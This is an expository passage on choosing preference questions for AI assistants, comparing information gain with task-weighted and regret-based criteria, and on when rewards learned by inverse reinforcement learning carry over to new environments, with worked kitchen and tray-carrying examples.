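Information gain ranks questions that Blackwell's theorem leaves unranked, so it must weight the tasks somehow. The weighting depends partly on the list of parameters. Ellis and colleagues object that information gain treats all parameters as equally important, even if some affect only a small fraction of the behaviours the system will ever compare.

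Suppose the kitchen model contains ten independent yes/no tastes in wine and one parameter for whether the person eats meat, with both answers equally likely each time. Each of the eleven questions has an information gain of 1 bit. If the assistant can ask five and chooses among them at random, it leaves out the meat question more often than not. A designer who described wine with a single parameter would get a different interview. If a taste is missing from the model, it has no entropy, so the system never asks about it. The designer has therefore already made a guess about the tasks by choosing the parameters.

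The rest of the weighting comes from the logarithm in the definition of entropy. Suppose the system's only task is to state a probability for each candidate utility function, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Tuisov proves that the value of a question in this task equals its information gain. Ellis and colleagues reach a similar result for reward learning, where their more general criterion reduces to information gain if a learned reward is scored by the log-probability of its parameters. A system that maximises information gain is therefore preparing for this particular forecasting task, which its user will probably never set.

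This logarithmic payoff is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting their true beliefs. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem is equivalent to some proper scoring rule, which pays whatever the best decision under the reported belief would have earned. The logarithmic rule corresponds to only one of many decision problems.

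Statisticians have worked out which decisions a proper scoring rule favours. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) presents two descriptions of these rules for yes/no events. In Savage's (1971), each rule comes from a convex function of the probability $p$, such as $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ for the logarithmic score and $p^2$ for the Brier score, which is based on squared error. In Schervish's (1989), each rule is a weighted mixture of simple decisions to act if the probability is above some threshold. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) traces the second idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

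The chilli example makes the mixture concrete. If the alternative to curry is worth $s$, the assistant should serve curry when its probability that the person loves chilli is above $s$. Each alternative is therefore one threshold decision. Writing $\mathrm{VOI}_s(q)$ for the value of a question when the alternative is worth $s$, the information gain in nats is

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VOI}_s(q)\,\frac{ds}{s(1-s)}$$

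The weight $1/(s(1-s))$ is 4 when $s$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $s$ is 0.01 or 0.99. A decision that requires 99% certainty thus counts about 25 times as much as one that requires only 50%. As *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes, the weight grows without bound as $s$ approaches 0 or 1, whereas the Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

This difference can change which question the system asks. Suppose the assistant could also ask directly whether the person likes chilli, and both lovers and haters would answer correctly 80% of the time. This question has an information gain of 0.28 bits, less than the 0.31 bits of the question about the hottest curry. But if the alternative dish is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, the direct question is worth 0.045 on average and the curry question only 0.042. Choosing by information gain picks the worse question because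 a yes to the curry question gives complete certainty, which the logarithm weights heavily. The loss here is tiny, and the logarithmic weighting could be sensible if the assistant's tasks required near-certainty.

Other popular measures contain a similar hidden assumption. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts Hand's analysis of the area under the ROC curve, a standard score for classifiers such as diagnostic tests. For a calibrated classifier, this score amounts to averaging the losses from errors over a particular, undesirable mix of decisions. Designers who know their decisions don't have to accept the mix that comes with a measure. According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), DeGroot extended entropy and mutual information to arbitrary loss functions, so a designer can measure uncertainty by the losses it would cause.

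### Language models asking without a decision

With a large language model, one can skip the formula and ask the model what would be worth finding out. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, tested whether models agree on the answer. They gave 11 open-weight models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, 142 short arguments about controversial subjects. Each model judged whether each argument contained information worth pursuing for each of 71 topics, for a total of 10,082 judgments per model. The score for each judgment was the probability the model assigned to answering "Yes". The models were not given a decision to make with the information.

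Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60, but those for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were only 0.09 to 0.22. The models agreed on obvious matches. For example, one argument was that a multi-party system could make majorities harder to reach, and every model scored it at least 0.84 for the topic of adopting such a system. But for the topic of opposing collectivism, the largest Llama model scored the same argument 1.00 and all three Qwen models scored it about zero.

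These differences added up over simulated interviews of 100 steps, which all used the same selection rule and varied only the model that scored the options. One Qwen model covered an average of 44.7 topics, compared with 32.9 for random selection. Phi-4-mini covered 23.4 and spent longer on each. Most models also didn't reliably mark down repeated information unless the prompt told them to. With that instruction, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average score of 0.26 to options very similar to something the respondent had already confirmed. Without it, the average was 0.89.

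Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured the judgments. They warn that the probabilities may not be comparable across models. Replacing "Yes" with "Valuable" changed the rankings only moderately for most models, but for Gemma the average correlation between the two versions was just 0.46. The study also used simulated respondents, who confirmed every view with probability 1/2.

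De Lima and Yang argue that the missing decision isn't a flaw, because interviewers often have no particular decision in mind and would miss unexpected discoveries if they kept to a checklist. For example, a job candidate might mention having worked at NASA, which would open up questions nobody had planned. Blackwell's theorem gives a reason to expect the models to disagree in such cases, since without weights on the tasks there is usually no correct ranking. But the experiment had no condition with a stated decision, so it's unclear how much stating one would have reduced the disagreement.

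## How are questions aimed at the tasks that are expected?

When a system's future tasks are partly known, it can score each question by only the information that bears on those tasks. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) describes this option for choosing which measurements to take while fitting a model. The rule for picking the next measurement depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. One rule maximises information about all of the model's parameters, and another maximises information about the model's predictions at inputs that matter. For the kitchen assistant, a prediction is which of two particular drinks the person would choose, and the inputs that matter are the choices that later requests will involve.

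MacKay also warned that these rules assume the model can represent the truth, and thought this might be their main weakness. Suppose the kitchen model has a single preference for hot or cold drinks, but the person likes coffee in the morning and iced tea at night. The assistant could ask about breakfast, treat the answer as evidence about the evening, and become confident for no good reason. Choosing the question for what it reveals about evening requests wouldn't help, because the model uses the same preference for both times of day.

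### Predicting the answers that tasks will need

Bickford Smith and colleagues turned MacKay's second rule into a general method, the *expected predictive information gain*. Let $y$ be the person's answer to a candidate question $q$, and let $y_t$ be the answer they would give to a target question $t$, one that a future task depends on. The score of the candidate is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P(t)}\Big[H(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H(y_t \mid y, q)\Big]$$

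The part in brackets is the mutual information between the two answers. It is zero if no answer to $q$ would change the system's prediction of $y_t$. The score averages this over the task distribution, so it is a *task-weighted information gain*. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, trace the score to MacKay's mean marginal information gain. MacKay used a fixed set of inputs and approximated the belief with a Gaussian. The newer version draws its targets from a distribution and works with most models that produce probabilities.

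A system can estimate the score in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of candidate utility functions from the current belief.
2. Draw a sample of target questions from the task distribution.
3. For each target, multiply each candidate's chance of giving answer $y$ by its chance of giving answer $y_t$, and average over the candidates. This gives the joint probability of each pair of answers.
4. Measure how far these joint probabilities are from what they would be if the two answers were independent, using the KL divergence, and average over the targets.

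The kitchen assistant has only two candidate utility functions, so it can skip the first step. If it asks about iced tea and coffee, and the target is the same choice on another day, the probability of the person picking iced tea both times is (0.88² + 0.31²) / 2, or 0.44, with β at 4. It would be 0.35 if the answers were independent. Including the other pairs of answers gives the question a score of 0.08 bits for this target. If the target is a choice between fruit and crisps, the question scores zero because both candidates make the same prediction. With drinks and snacks equally common, the question scores 0.04 bits on average, even though its information gain about the utility function is 0.26 bits. The drop from 0.26 to 0.08 comes from the person's inconsistency, since someone who knew the utility function still couldn't fully predict the next answer.

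The targets can be questions that no one is able to ask. In an example from Kirsch and colleagues, researchers may want to predict the structure of complex human proteins but can only crystallise simpler ones. They can choose the simple proteins that would reveal the most about the complex ones. Similarly, an assistant could ask about ordinary meals to prepare for a wedding.

Kirsch and colleagues also study a joint version, which measures information about all the target answers together instead of averaging over them one at a time. It is easier to approximate when a system selects many questions at once, but it fits repeated tasks less well. Suppose ten future requests all depend on whether the person likes red wine. A reliable answer gives one bit about each request, but only one bit about all ten together, because it is the same bit. The utility from the ten requests adds up, so a system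 that expects all of them should count the answer ten times.

### Results with known and unknown targets

As the example of the very sweet drinks suggested, inputs far from anything the system has observed tend to provide the most information about the parameters. A real system picks from a finite pool of candidates, but as Kirsch and colleagues point out, enlarging the pool adds more unusual ones, which the parameter-based rule then selects. Predictions can therefore get worse as the pool grows, even if the new candidates come from the same source as the old ones.

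Removing unusual candidates beforehand isn't a reliable fix, because the answer to a question about raw chillies, which nobody will order, may still predict who will enjoy a curry. The system has to account for how the answers relate to each other, which expected predictive information gain measures directly.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two rules on classification problems, where each "question" is a request for the correct label of an example. The first problem used points in a plane, with 100,000 candidates to choose from. After 50 labels, the parameter-based rule had produced a much less accurate model than random selection, while the predictive rule did well. On three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings), the predictive rule matched or beat the parameter-based rule with both models tested.

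They also trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits. In one version, the network had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. A request to label any other digit returned "neither". The predictive rule beat the parameter-based rule in every version, and its lead was largest in this one, where four-fifths of the pool was irrelevant to the task.

In other runs, the system had no examples from the true target distribution. In some it was given only the frequency of each digit in the task, and in others it drew its targets from the pool. The predictive rule performed well in both cases. This is encouraging for a designer with only a vague forecast, but 1s and 7s still made up a fifth of the pool, so plenty of relevant targets remained among the irrelevant ones. The experiment didn't test a distribution that leaves out the tasks that later arrive.

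Most of these experiments allowed 300 labels, far more questions than a person would want to answer. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) examined smaller budgets on 20 classification datasets. Its experiments used a pretrained model that takes labelled table rows as input and doesn't need retraining. To estimate the effect of a new label, the system adds a row with a hypothetical label and runs the model again.

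For about the first 40 labels, the best rule ignored the targets and spread its choices across varied examples that the model was unsure about. The predictive rule overtook it at around 60 labels. After 100 labels, or fewer on the smallest datasets, the predictive rule was ahead on 15 of the 20 datasets, with an average accuracy, corrected for chance agreement, of 0.578 against 0.549. According to Frey, the predictive rule lagged at first because, with very few labels, the model's predictions about the targets carry too little information to guide the choice. An assistant limited to five questions might never get past this stage, unless it starts with a good model of what people in general prefer.

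Frey also tried a much simpler rule, which finds the targets the model is least certain about and asks for the label of the most similar example in the pool. This did about as well as the predictive rule in roughly an eighth of the computing time. A household assistant could similarly find the expected request it is least sure how to handle and ask about the most similar case available. Both rules need examples of the targets, though not their labels, before the questions begin.

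### Choosing which differences between rewards matter

Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify which differences between reward functions matter by supplying an alignment measure $f(R_w, R_{w'})$, which is higher when two reward functions agree in the relevant respects. Ideally, the system would choose questions that bring its learned reward into agreement with the person's true one. Because the true reward is unknown, the system treats each candidate as possibly the true one and searches for questions that will leave it with candidates that agree with each other.

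Like most systems, this one looks only one question ahead. It chooses the question with the highest value of

$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y \mid q, w)\,P(y \mid q, w')\,f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(y \mid q, w)\big]}$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are two independent draws from the current belief. If both candidates would probably give a possible answer $y$, that answer can't separate them, and the pair gets a large weight. If they also disagree about something important, $f$ is low, which lowers the question's score. Dividing by each answer's probability and summing over the answers gives the average alignment after the update. The system only has to sample from its current belief, which takes much less computation than sampling from a new belief for every answer to every question.

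Ordinary information gain is a special case of the formula, in which $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to $w$. This $f$ doesn't depend on $w'$, so the terms involving $w'$ cancel with the denominator. This leaves the expected log-probability of the parameters after the answer, which is the negative entropy of the updated belief. The entropy before the question is the same for every candidate question, so minimising the entropy afterwards maximises information gain. With this $f$, the system gets no credit for narrowing its belief to several reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour.

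Ellis and colleagues tested three other measures:

- **Log-likelihood.** For a chosen set of comparisons, this adds up the log-probability that one reward function gives to the options the other ranks higher, and then does the same in reverse.
- **EPIC distance.** This measures how far apart two reward functions are, while ignoring certain changes to a reward that never alter the best behaviour.
- **Projection distance.** This converts each reward function into probabilities of choosing each trajectory from a chosen list, and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

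The comparisons in the first measure and the trajectories in the third represent the future tasks. Suppose people can answer questions only about a simulated robot, but the designer will use the learned reward on a real one. The system then searches for questions among the simulator's trajectories and computes $f$ on the real robot's. This requires examples of what the real robot could do, but people don't have to evaluate them.

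### Three tests in new domains

In three experiments, Ellis and colleagues had the system ask questions in a source domain and measured the learned reward in a target domain. They simulated all the answers with the logistic model, setting β so that about 95% of them agreed with the true reward.

In the first experiment, each trajectory had 15 numerical features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. All 15 features followed a standard normal distribution in the source domain. In the target domain, ten of them took values very close to −1 or +1. The researchers generated 50 random sets of true weights. Choosing questions with either the log-likelihood or the projection measure gave better-aligned rewards than information gain did, and each version scored best on the measure it used to choose questions.

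This shift changed the shape of the features' distribution but left their mean unchanged and their variance nearly so. Each weight therefore contributed about as much to the rewards in the target domain as in the source. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle a harder and perhaps more common situation, where some preferences stop mattering after the move and others start to matter more.

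In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient had to learn where the patient wanted the spoon. The questions showed movements of a Sawyer arm, while the learned reward was for a different type of arm, a Jaco. The researchers sampled 20 spoon positions and ran the experiment 100 times. All three alignment measures led to better rewards than information gain did, whichever of the three was used for scoring.

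In the third, the task was to judge the quality of Reddit comments. The system asked about comments from a forum for veterinary questions and applied the learned reward to a philosophy forum. Each comment had features such as sentiment, reading difficulty and relevance to the original post. The comments were real, but the preferences were again 50 random sets of weights. The log-likelihood and projection versions both beat information gain. Surprisingly, the log-likelihood version did better than the projection version even on the projection measure, except when there were few questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the system chose one question at a time.

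Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 85% over information gain. But they scored the rewards by alignment, the quantity the method was designed to improve, and didn't measure regret from decisions in the new domain. They also didn't test a version that computed $f$ on source-domain trajectories, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from knowing the target domain. Some of it may have come from comparing behaviour instead of parameters, which would help even if the tasks never changed.

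Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022), in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*, developed a closely related method for scientific experiments. The scientist defines a distance between two models, and the system picks experiments that tend to shrink the average distance between the models that remain plausible. They show that learning all $d$ weights in a linear model takes at least on the order of $d$ observations. If the scientist cares about only $k$ of the weights, on the order of $k$ observations can be enough, as long as there are enough candidate experiments to choose from. For a household robot with 50 preference weights and tasks that depend on three of them, the number of observations needed could scale with three rather than 50.

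In simulations with ten weights, the method never did worse than information gain. It had a clearer advantage when the goal was narrow, such as finding out whether a particular weight was positive or negative. The gains were larger for logistic models than for linear regression.

Tosh and colleagues also replayed a cancer drug screen that covered 100 drugs and 20 cell lines. They were looking for drugs that are safe for most cell lines but highly toxic to at least one. With 5% of the experiments done, their method ranked a drug of this kind above another drug 60% of the time, while information gain did so 50% of the time, the same as chance. With 10% of the experiments done, the figures were 71% and 67%.

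### Asking about the costliest disagreement

If the system can compute the best behaviour for any reward function, it can use regret directly to choose questions. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) does this for robots choosing paths. A path's cost is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights. The system finds the best path for every set of weights that fits the answers so far, then shows the person the two paths with the largest regret between them. Regret here is the cost of one path divided by the cost of the other, using the weights for which the other is best. In the version that Ellis and colleagues describe, regret is a difference in reward, and the system multiplies it by the probabilities of the two candidate reward functions so that unlikely ones count less.

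With the dinner guest, for example, a maximum-regret rule would ignore the napkins and compare one dinner with meat and one without.

Wilde and colleagues found much the same pattern in a simulated self-driving car as in the tracked vehicle with car-like steering. Across 3,000 random sets of weights, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values. In their simulations, the robot learned good behaviour faster from maximum-regret questions than from earlier methods. The questions were also easier to answer because the two paths in each one differed a lot in cost.

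*Information-directed reward learning*, which Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2021, also focuses on behaviour. As Ellis and colleagues describe it, the system gathers information about the differences among policies (rules for which action to take in each state) that could still be the best. Asking about a preference that affects all of these policies equally reveals little about which one is best.

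Both methods require a lot of information about the task. Maximum-regret questions require the starting state, the possible actions and their effects, and a planner that finds the best path for any set of weights. Information-directed reward learning requires a set of plausibly optimal policies, which a system normally can't work out without knowing the environment. The log-likelihood and projection measures require only sample comparisons or trajectories from the target domain, and expected predictive information gain requires only sample target questions. These measures are easier to use when the designer has a rough idea of what will come up but no model of it. But a designer can't tell from sample questions alone how bad a wrong choice would be.

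### When the most informative question isn't the most valuable

In the example with tastes A and B, choosing the question with the highest information gain, weighted by how often each task occurs, leads to the wrong question when the probability of a type-1 task is between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.6, the weighted gain is 0.6 bits for A and 0.4 bits for B. But the answer about A is worth only 0.3, while the answer about B is worth 0.8, because the stakes are four times as high in type-2 tasks.

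The obvious fix is to multiply the bits for each task by its stakes. This works if people always report their tastes correctly. The table also shows the results when they report taste B correctly only 75% of the time.

| Measure | Ask about A | Ask about B, always correct | Ask about B, 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-weighted information gain | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.08 bits |
| The same, multiplied by the stakes | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
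| Fall in average regret between two candidates | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value of information | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the last column, asking about B is still better, with a value of 0.40 against 0.30 for A, but multiplying the bits by the stakes gives A twice the score of B. The two measures disagree because an answer that is right 75% of the time carries less than a fifth of a bit about the taste but takes the system halfway from guessing to certainty about which choice to make.

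This happens because task-weighted information gain still contains a logarithm. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, in classification, maximising it is equivalent to minimising the model's expected prediction error, measured as the negative log-probability the model gives to the correct answer. Choosing questions by this score therefore still prepares the system to forecast, though it now forecasts the person's answers instead of the parameters.

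A designer could use the approach of Ellis and colleagues and set $f$ to negative regret. The resulting rule, shown in the third row of the table, ranks the questions correctly when all the answers are reliable, but also favours A in the noisy case. Tosh and colleagues explain that this kind of average measures the expected loss of a system that draws one candidate at random from its belief and acts as if that candidate were true. After a 75%-reliable answer about B, such a system would choose correctly 62.5% of the time, whereas a system that acted on the more likely taste would be right 75% of the time. The rule undervalues the noisy answer because it measures the loss of a system that uses that answer poorly.

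Task-weighted information gain, like ordinary information gain, can solve the one-step planner's problem in the example of the curry with coriander and chilli. Suppose the target is whether curry is a better dish than pasta for this person. The chance that it is better is 1/4, and asking about coriander gives 0.31 bits about the target, so the planner has a reason to ask the first question. If the answer is yes, asking about chilli then gives 1 bit. Unlike ordinary information gain, task-weighted information gain would be zero for a question about wine that has no bearing on the dish.

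In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) keep value as the measure and try to make it practical to compute. Computing it exactly means solving the decision again for every possible result of every possible experiment, which can take too long when someone is waiting. They instead train a neural network in advance on many simulated sequences of experiments. One part of the network proposes the next experiment, and another predicts the results that the decision depends on. The training accounts for later experiments, so such a network could in principle learn to ask about coriander because a question about chilli can follow.

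They found that the network led to better decisions than methods that chose experiments without considering the decision. An assistant that elicited preferences this way would do most of its computation before the interview. The designer would have to choose which tasks to simulate during training, so the network's questions would reflect a guess about tasks made before the system had interacted with the person.

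## When does a reward learned in one environment work in another?

Asking people about their preferences ahead of time helps only if their answers still apply to later tasks. Russell argued that reward functions carry over to a changed environment. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so a robot can learn one that matches everything its owner did in one house and still act badly in another.

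### Same behaviour, different rewards

Suppose a robot learns to carry a tray of glasses by watching its owner, who can walk fast or slowly. In their current house, walking fast breaks the glasses 20% of the time, and walking slowly never does. The table gives the owner's true reward function and a very different one that also fits the owner's behaviour.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
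| Fast, glasses intact | 10 | −5 |
| Fast, glasses broken | −30 | 30 |
| Slow, glasses intact | 5 | 5 |
| Average for walking fast, 20% breakage | 2 | 2 |
| Average for walking fast, 60% breakage | −14 | 16 |

In this house, both functions give walking fast an average reward of 2 and walking slowly 5. Under either function, an owner who always takes the best option walks slowly, and one who follows the logistic model with β at 1 walks slowly 95% of the time. The robot therefore can't learn from the owner's choices whether the owner hates broken glasses or loves them, however long it watches.

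Then they move to a house with uneven floors, where walking fast breaks the glasses 60% of the time and walking slowly is still safe. A robot with the alternative reward now walks fast, because it expects a reward of 16 from walking fast and 5 from walking slowly. The true average reward for walking fast is −14, so the robot's regret is 19.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average the same:

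$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

The owner's behaviour in the first house does not limit the reward for results that are impossible there. For example, walking slowly never breaks a glass in that house, so the reward for walking slowly and breaking one can take any value.

The other main source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

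$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount rate γ is the weight on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. In the sum of discounted rewards along a trajectory, the potential added at each step cancels the potential subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The totals for all trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

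The cancellation works only at the discount rate used for the shaping. Suppose the kitchen assistant can serve yesterday's bread now, worth 1, or bake and serve fresh bread one step later, worth 2. With γ at 0.9, baking is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Giving the "baking" state a potential of −1, and every other state zero, changes the reward for starting to bake to −0.9 and the reward for finishing to 3. Baking is still worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.8. If the person is in more of a hurry and γ is 0.6, baking is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 under the true reward function but only −0.9 + 0.6 × 3 = 0.9 under the shaped one. An assistant using the shaped function therefore serves yesterday's bread and loses 0.2.

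When a reward function can depend only on the state and the action, neither change is available separately, apart from adding a constant. But the two together still are. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe everything that remains open with one formula, which they take from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. It assumes an expert who values some randomness for its own sake, with weight λ, and so takes every action with positive probability. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, then for any function $v$ of the state, the reward function

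$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes exactly this behaviour optimal. A house with 100 states leaves 100 numbers to choose freely. The transition probabilities $P$ also appear in the formula, so a choice of $v$ that made no difference in one house can change the best behaviour in another.

### How little a single environment guarantees

Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can leave a reward function correct in one environment but wrong by almost any amount in another. For any two environments, if an action taken in some state has different next-state probabilities in each, a reward function can fit the first environment perfectly and give that action any average reward in the second. A single function can do this for all such states and actions at once.

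The tray example shows why. Let $x$ be the reward for walking fast with the glasses intact and $y$ the reward for breaking them. To fit the first house, the rewards must satisfy 0.8$x$ + 0.2$y$ = 2. For walking fast to have an average reward of $L$ in the second house, they must also satisfy 0.4$x$ + 0.6$y$ = $L$. These two equations have a solution for any $L$, and setting $L$ to 16 gives the values in the table, $x$ = −5 and $y$ = 30.

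The breakage rates don't have to be far apart. If the second house broke the glasses 21% of the time instead of 60%, an average of 16 would still be possible, but $x$ would have to be −278 and $y$ 1,122. A designer who knows that rewards lie between −30 and 30 can rule this function out. The theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, which is partly why it applies to even the smallest change in the environment.

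*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for the three standard models of how experts behave: they always act optimally, they follow a sequential version of the logistic model, or they trade reward against randomness, as in the formula above. Under all three models, a reward function learned from demonstrations may not have the right optimal behaviour once the transition probabilities change. The same is true if the discount rate changes, unless the actions have no effect on what happens next. Changing only where the task starts is safe, as long as the expert's behaviour is known in every state.

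Skalse and Abate show that a learned reward function may favour the wrong behaviour even in the original environment if the system did not assume the expert's true discount rate when learning. They point out that designers usually choose this rate somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people seem to discount hyperbolically. The weight such a person gives to a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones, so no single value of γ describes their discounting.

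These results assume unlimited data, so more demonstrations in the same house wouldn't help. They are also worst-case results. They show that a bad reward function fits the data, but a learning algorithm with sensible starting beliefs might never choose it. Most people would start out thinking it very unlikely that an owner enjoys smashing glasses. The proofs also require the learned reward function to have exactly the right optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect behaviour to stay similar when the environment and discount rate change only slightly, but they don't analyse this case in their 2023 paper.

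The results on changed dynamics also assume that rewards can depend on the next state and that any reward function is possible. Restricting the set of reward functions can remove the counterexamples. For example, Skalse and Abate give a case where only one transition has a nonzero reward. The discount rate then doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so an error in it does no harm.

### Comparisons can settle what demonstrations leave open

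The robot could have corrected its mistake with the tray by asking the owner to choose between two fast walks, one that ends with intact glasses and one that ends with broken ones. The owner would choose the first, which would rule out the alternative reward. A comparison like this can separate results that demonstrations leave mixed together, because demonstrations only reveal choices between actions, each of which has several possible results.

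Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined.

| Data from one environment | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Redistribution, potential shaping, and rewards for transitions that can't be reached |
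| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions that can't be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, and rewards for impossible transitions |

Comparisons of trajectory fragments are the most informative because a fragment can be as short as one step. A reward function learned from them still works if a new environment only makes familiar transitions more or less likely. If the environment makes new transitions possible, such as breaking a glass while walking slowly, the data provide no information about their rewards. A reward function learned from comparisons of complete trajectories also still works when only the likelihood of familiar transitions changes.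 However, these comparisons can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by potential shaping, so a change in the discount rate can still cause errors.

Answers with mistakes can be more informative than perfect ones. Under the logistic model, how often a person makes mistakes shows how large the difference in reward is, while a person who never makes a mistake reveals only the order. In the glasses example, the order is fast and intact, slow and intact, then broken, whether a breakage is worth −30 or −1. But in the first house, walking fast is better if a breakage is worth −1, with an average of 7.8, and walking slowly is better if it is worth −30. Error-free comparisons of these walks therefore don't determine what to do even in the house where the person gave them.

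The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the logistic model being right, on the system knowing β, and on enough repeated answers to estimate each frequency. No one would answer the same question about a tray hundreds of times, so a system would have to combine comparisons with prior beliefs, or ask about gambles, which reveal the size of the differences directly. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's preferences between gambles over complete trajectories determine the reward function up to scale, potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for unreachable transitions.

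### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the designer knows that the person cares only about which states occur, not which actions led to them. Amin and colleagues prove that two such reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. Learning the reward function up to a constant is therefore enough for any task.

One direction is easy. Adding the same amount to every state's reward raises the value of every behaviour equally, so the ranking doesn't change. For the converse, suppose two reward functions θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant. Amin and colleagues construct a task that exposes the difference:

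1. Set the known task reward to −θ′. Someone with reward function θ′ now has a total reward of zero in every state and is indifferent between all behaviours.
2. Someone with reward function θ has a higher total in some state $j$ than in another state $i$.
3. Let the person choose in state $i$ between staying there and moving to $j$ for good. The person with θ′ doesn't mind which, but the person with θ strictly prefers to move.

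The known task reward also fixes the scale of the learned reward. Suppose a good parking space is worth 1 and boxing in another driver carries a penalty of 0.6. Doubling only the penalty, to 1.2, would make the car give up the space, so the system can't treat the two penalties as equivalent. In most other work on inverse reinforcement learning, doubling all the rewards doesn't change what an optimal expert does.

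This theorem describes what the system must learn, but doesn't guarantee that the available data are enough to learn it. A single environment can be enough if the expert is noisy in the way that Rolland and colleagues assume and the actions differ enough in their effects. To check the second condition, the system subtracts one table of transition probabilities from the other for each pair of actions, stacks the differences, and counts the linearly independent rows. The expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward function up to a constant exactly when this count, the *rank*, is one less than the number of states. If all actions have the same effects, the rank is zero and the expert's choices provide no information about the reward.

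But a wrong restriction can be worse than none. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner cares only about the final state of the glasses and not about speed. In the first house, walking fast is worth 3 less than walking slowly. The robot attributes all of that difference to the 20% breakage rate and concludes that a breakage lowers the reward by 15. When it moves to a house where walking fast breaks the glasses only 1% of the time, it still walks slowly, because speed has no value in its model. The true average rewards there are 9.6 for walking fast and 5 for walking slowly, so it loses 4.6 on each trip. More demonstrations in the first house would only make it more confident in its wrong estimate.

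### Watching experts in two environments

Without such a restriction, observing the same preferences in a second environment can help. Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward function depends on the state and action, that both experts have the same one, and that both are noisy in the way described above. The formula for the rewards that fit each expert contains an unknown function of the state, $v_1$ for the first expert and $v_2$ for the second. Since both formulas must give the same reward, the system can set them equal:

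$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}T^1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\sum_{s'}T^2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}$$

Here $T^1$ and $T^2$ are the transition probabilities in the two environments. The system observes the right-hand side. The unknowns on the left are two numbers for each state, and there is one equation for each combination of state and action. With $|S|$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function is determined up to a constant exactly when

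$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. A rank of 2|S| would determine every unknown. That can't happen, because adding a constant to all the rewards never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The rank condition requires it to be the only one.

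The condition held in all 100 random tests that Rolland and colleagues ran with 18 states and five actions, where the required rank is 35. It also held for a 100-state grid in which moves did not go as intended 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other. Two experts with different discount rates in the same grid also satisfied it.

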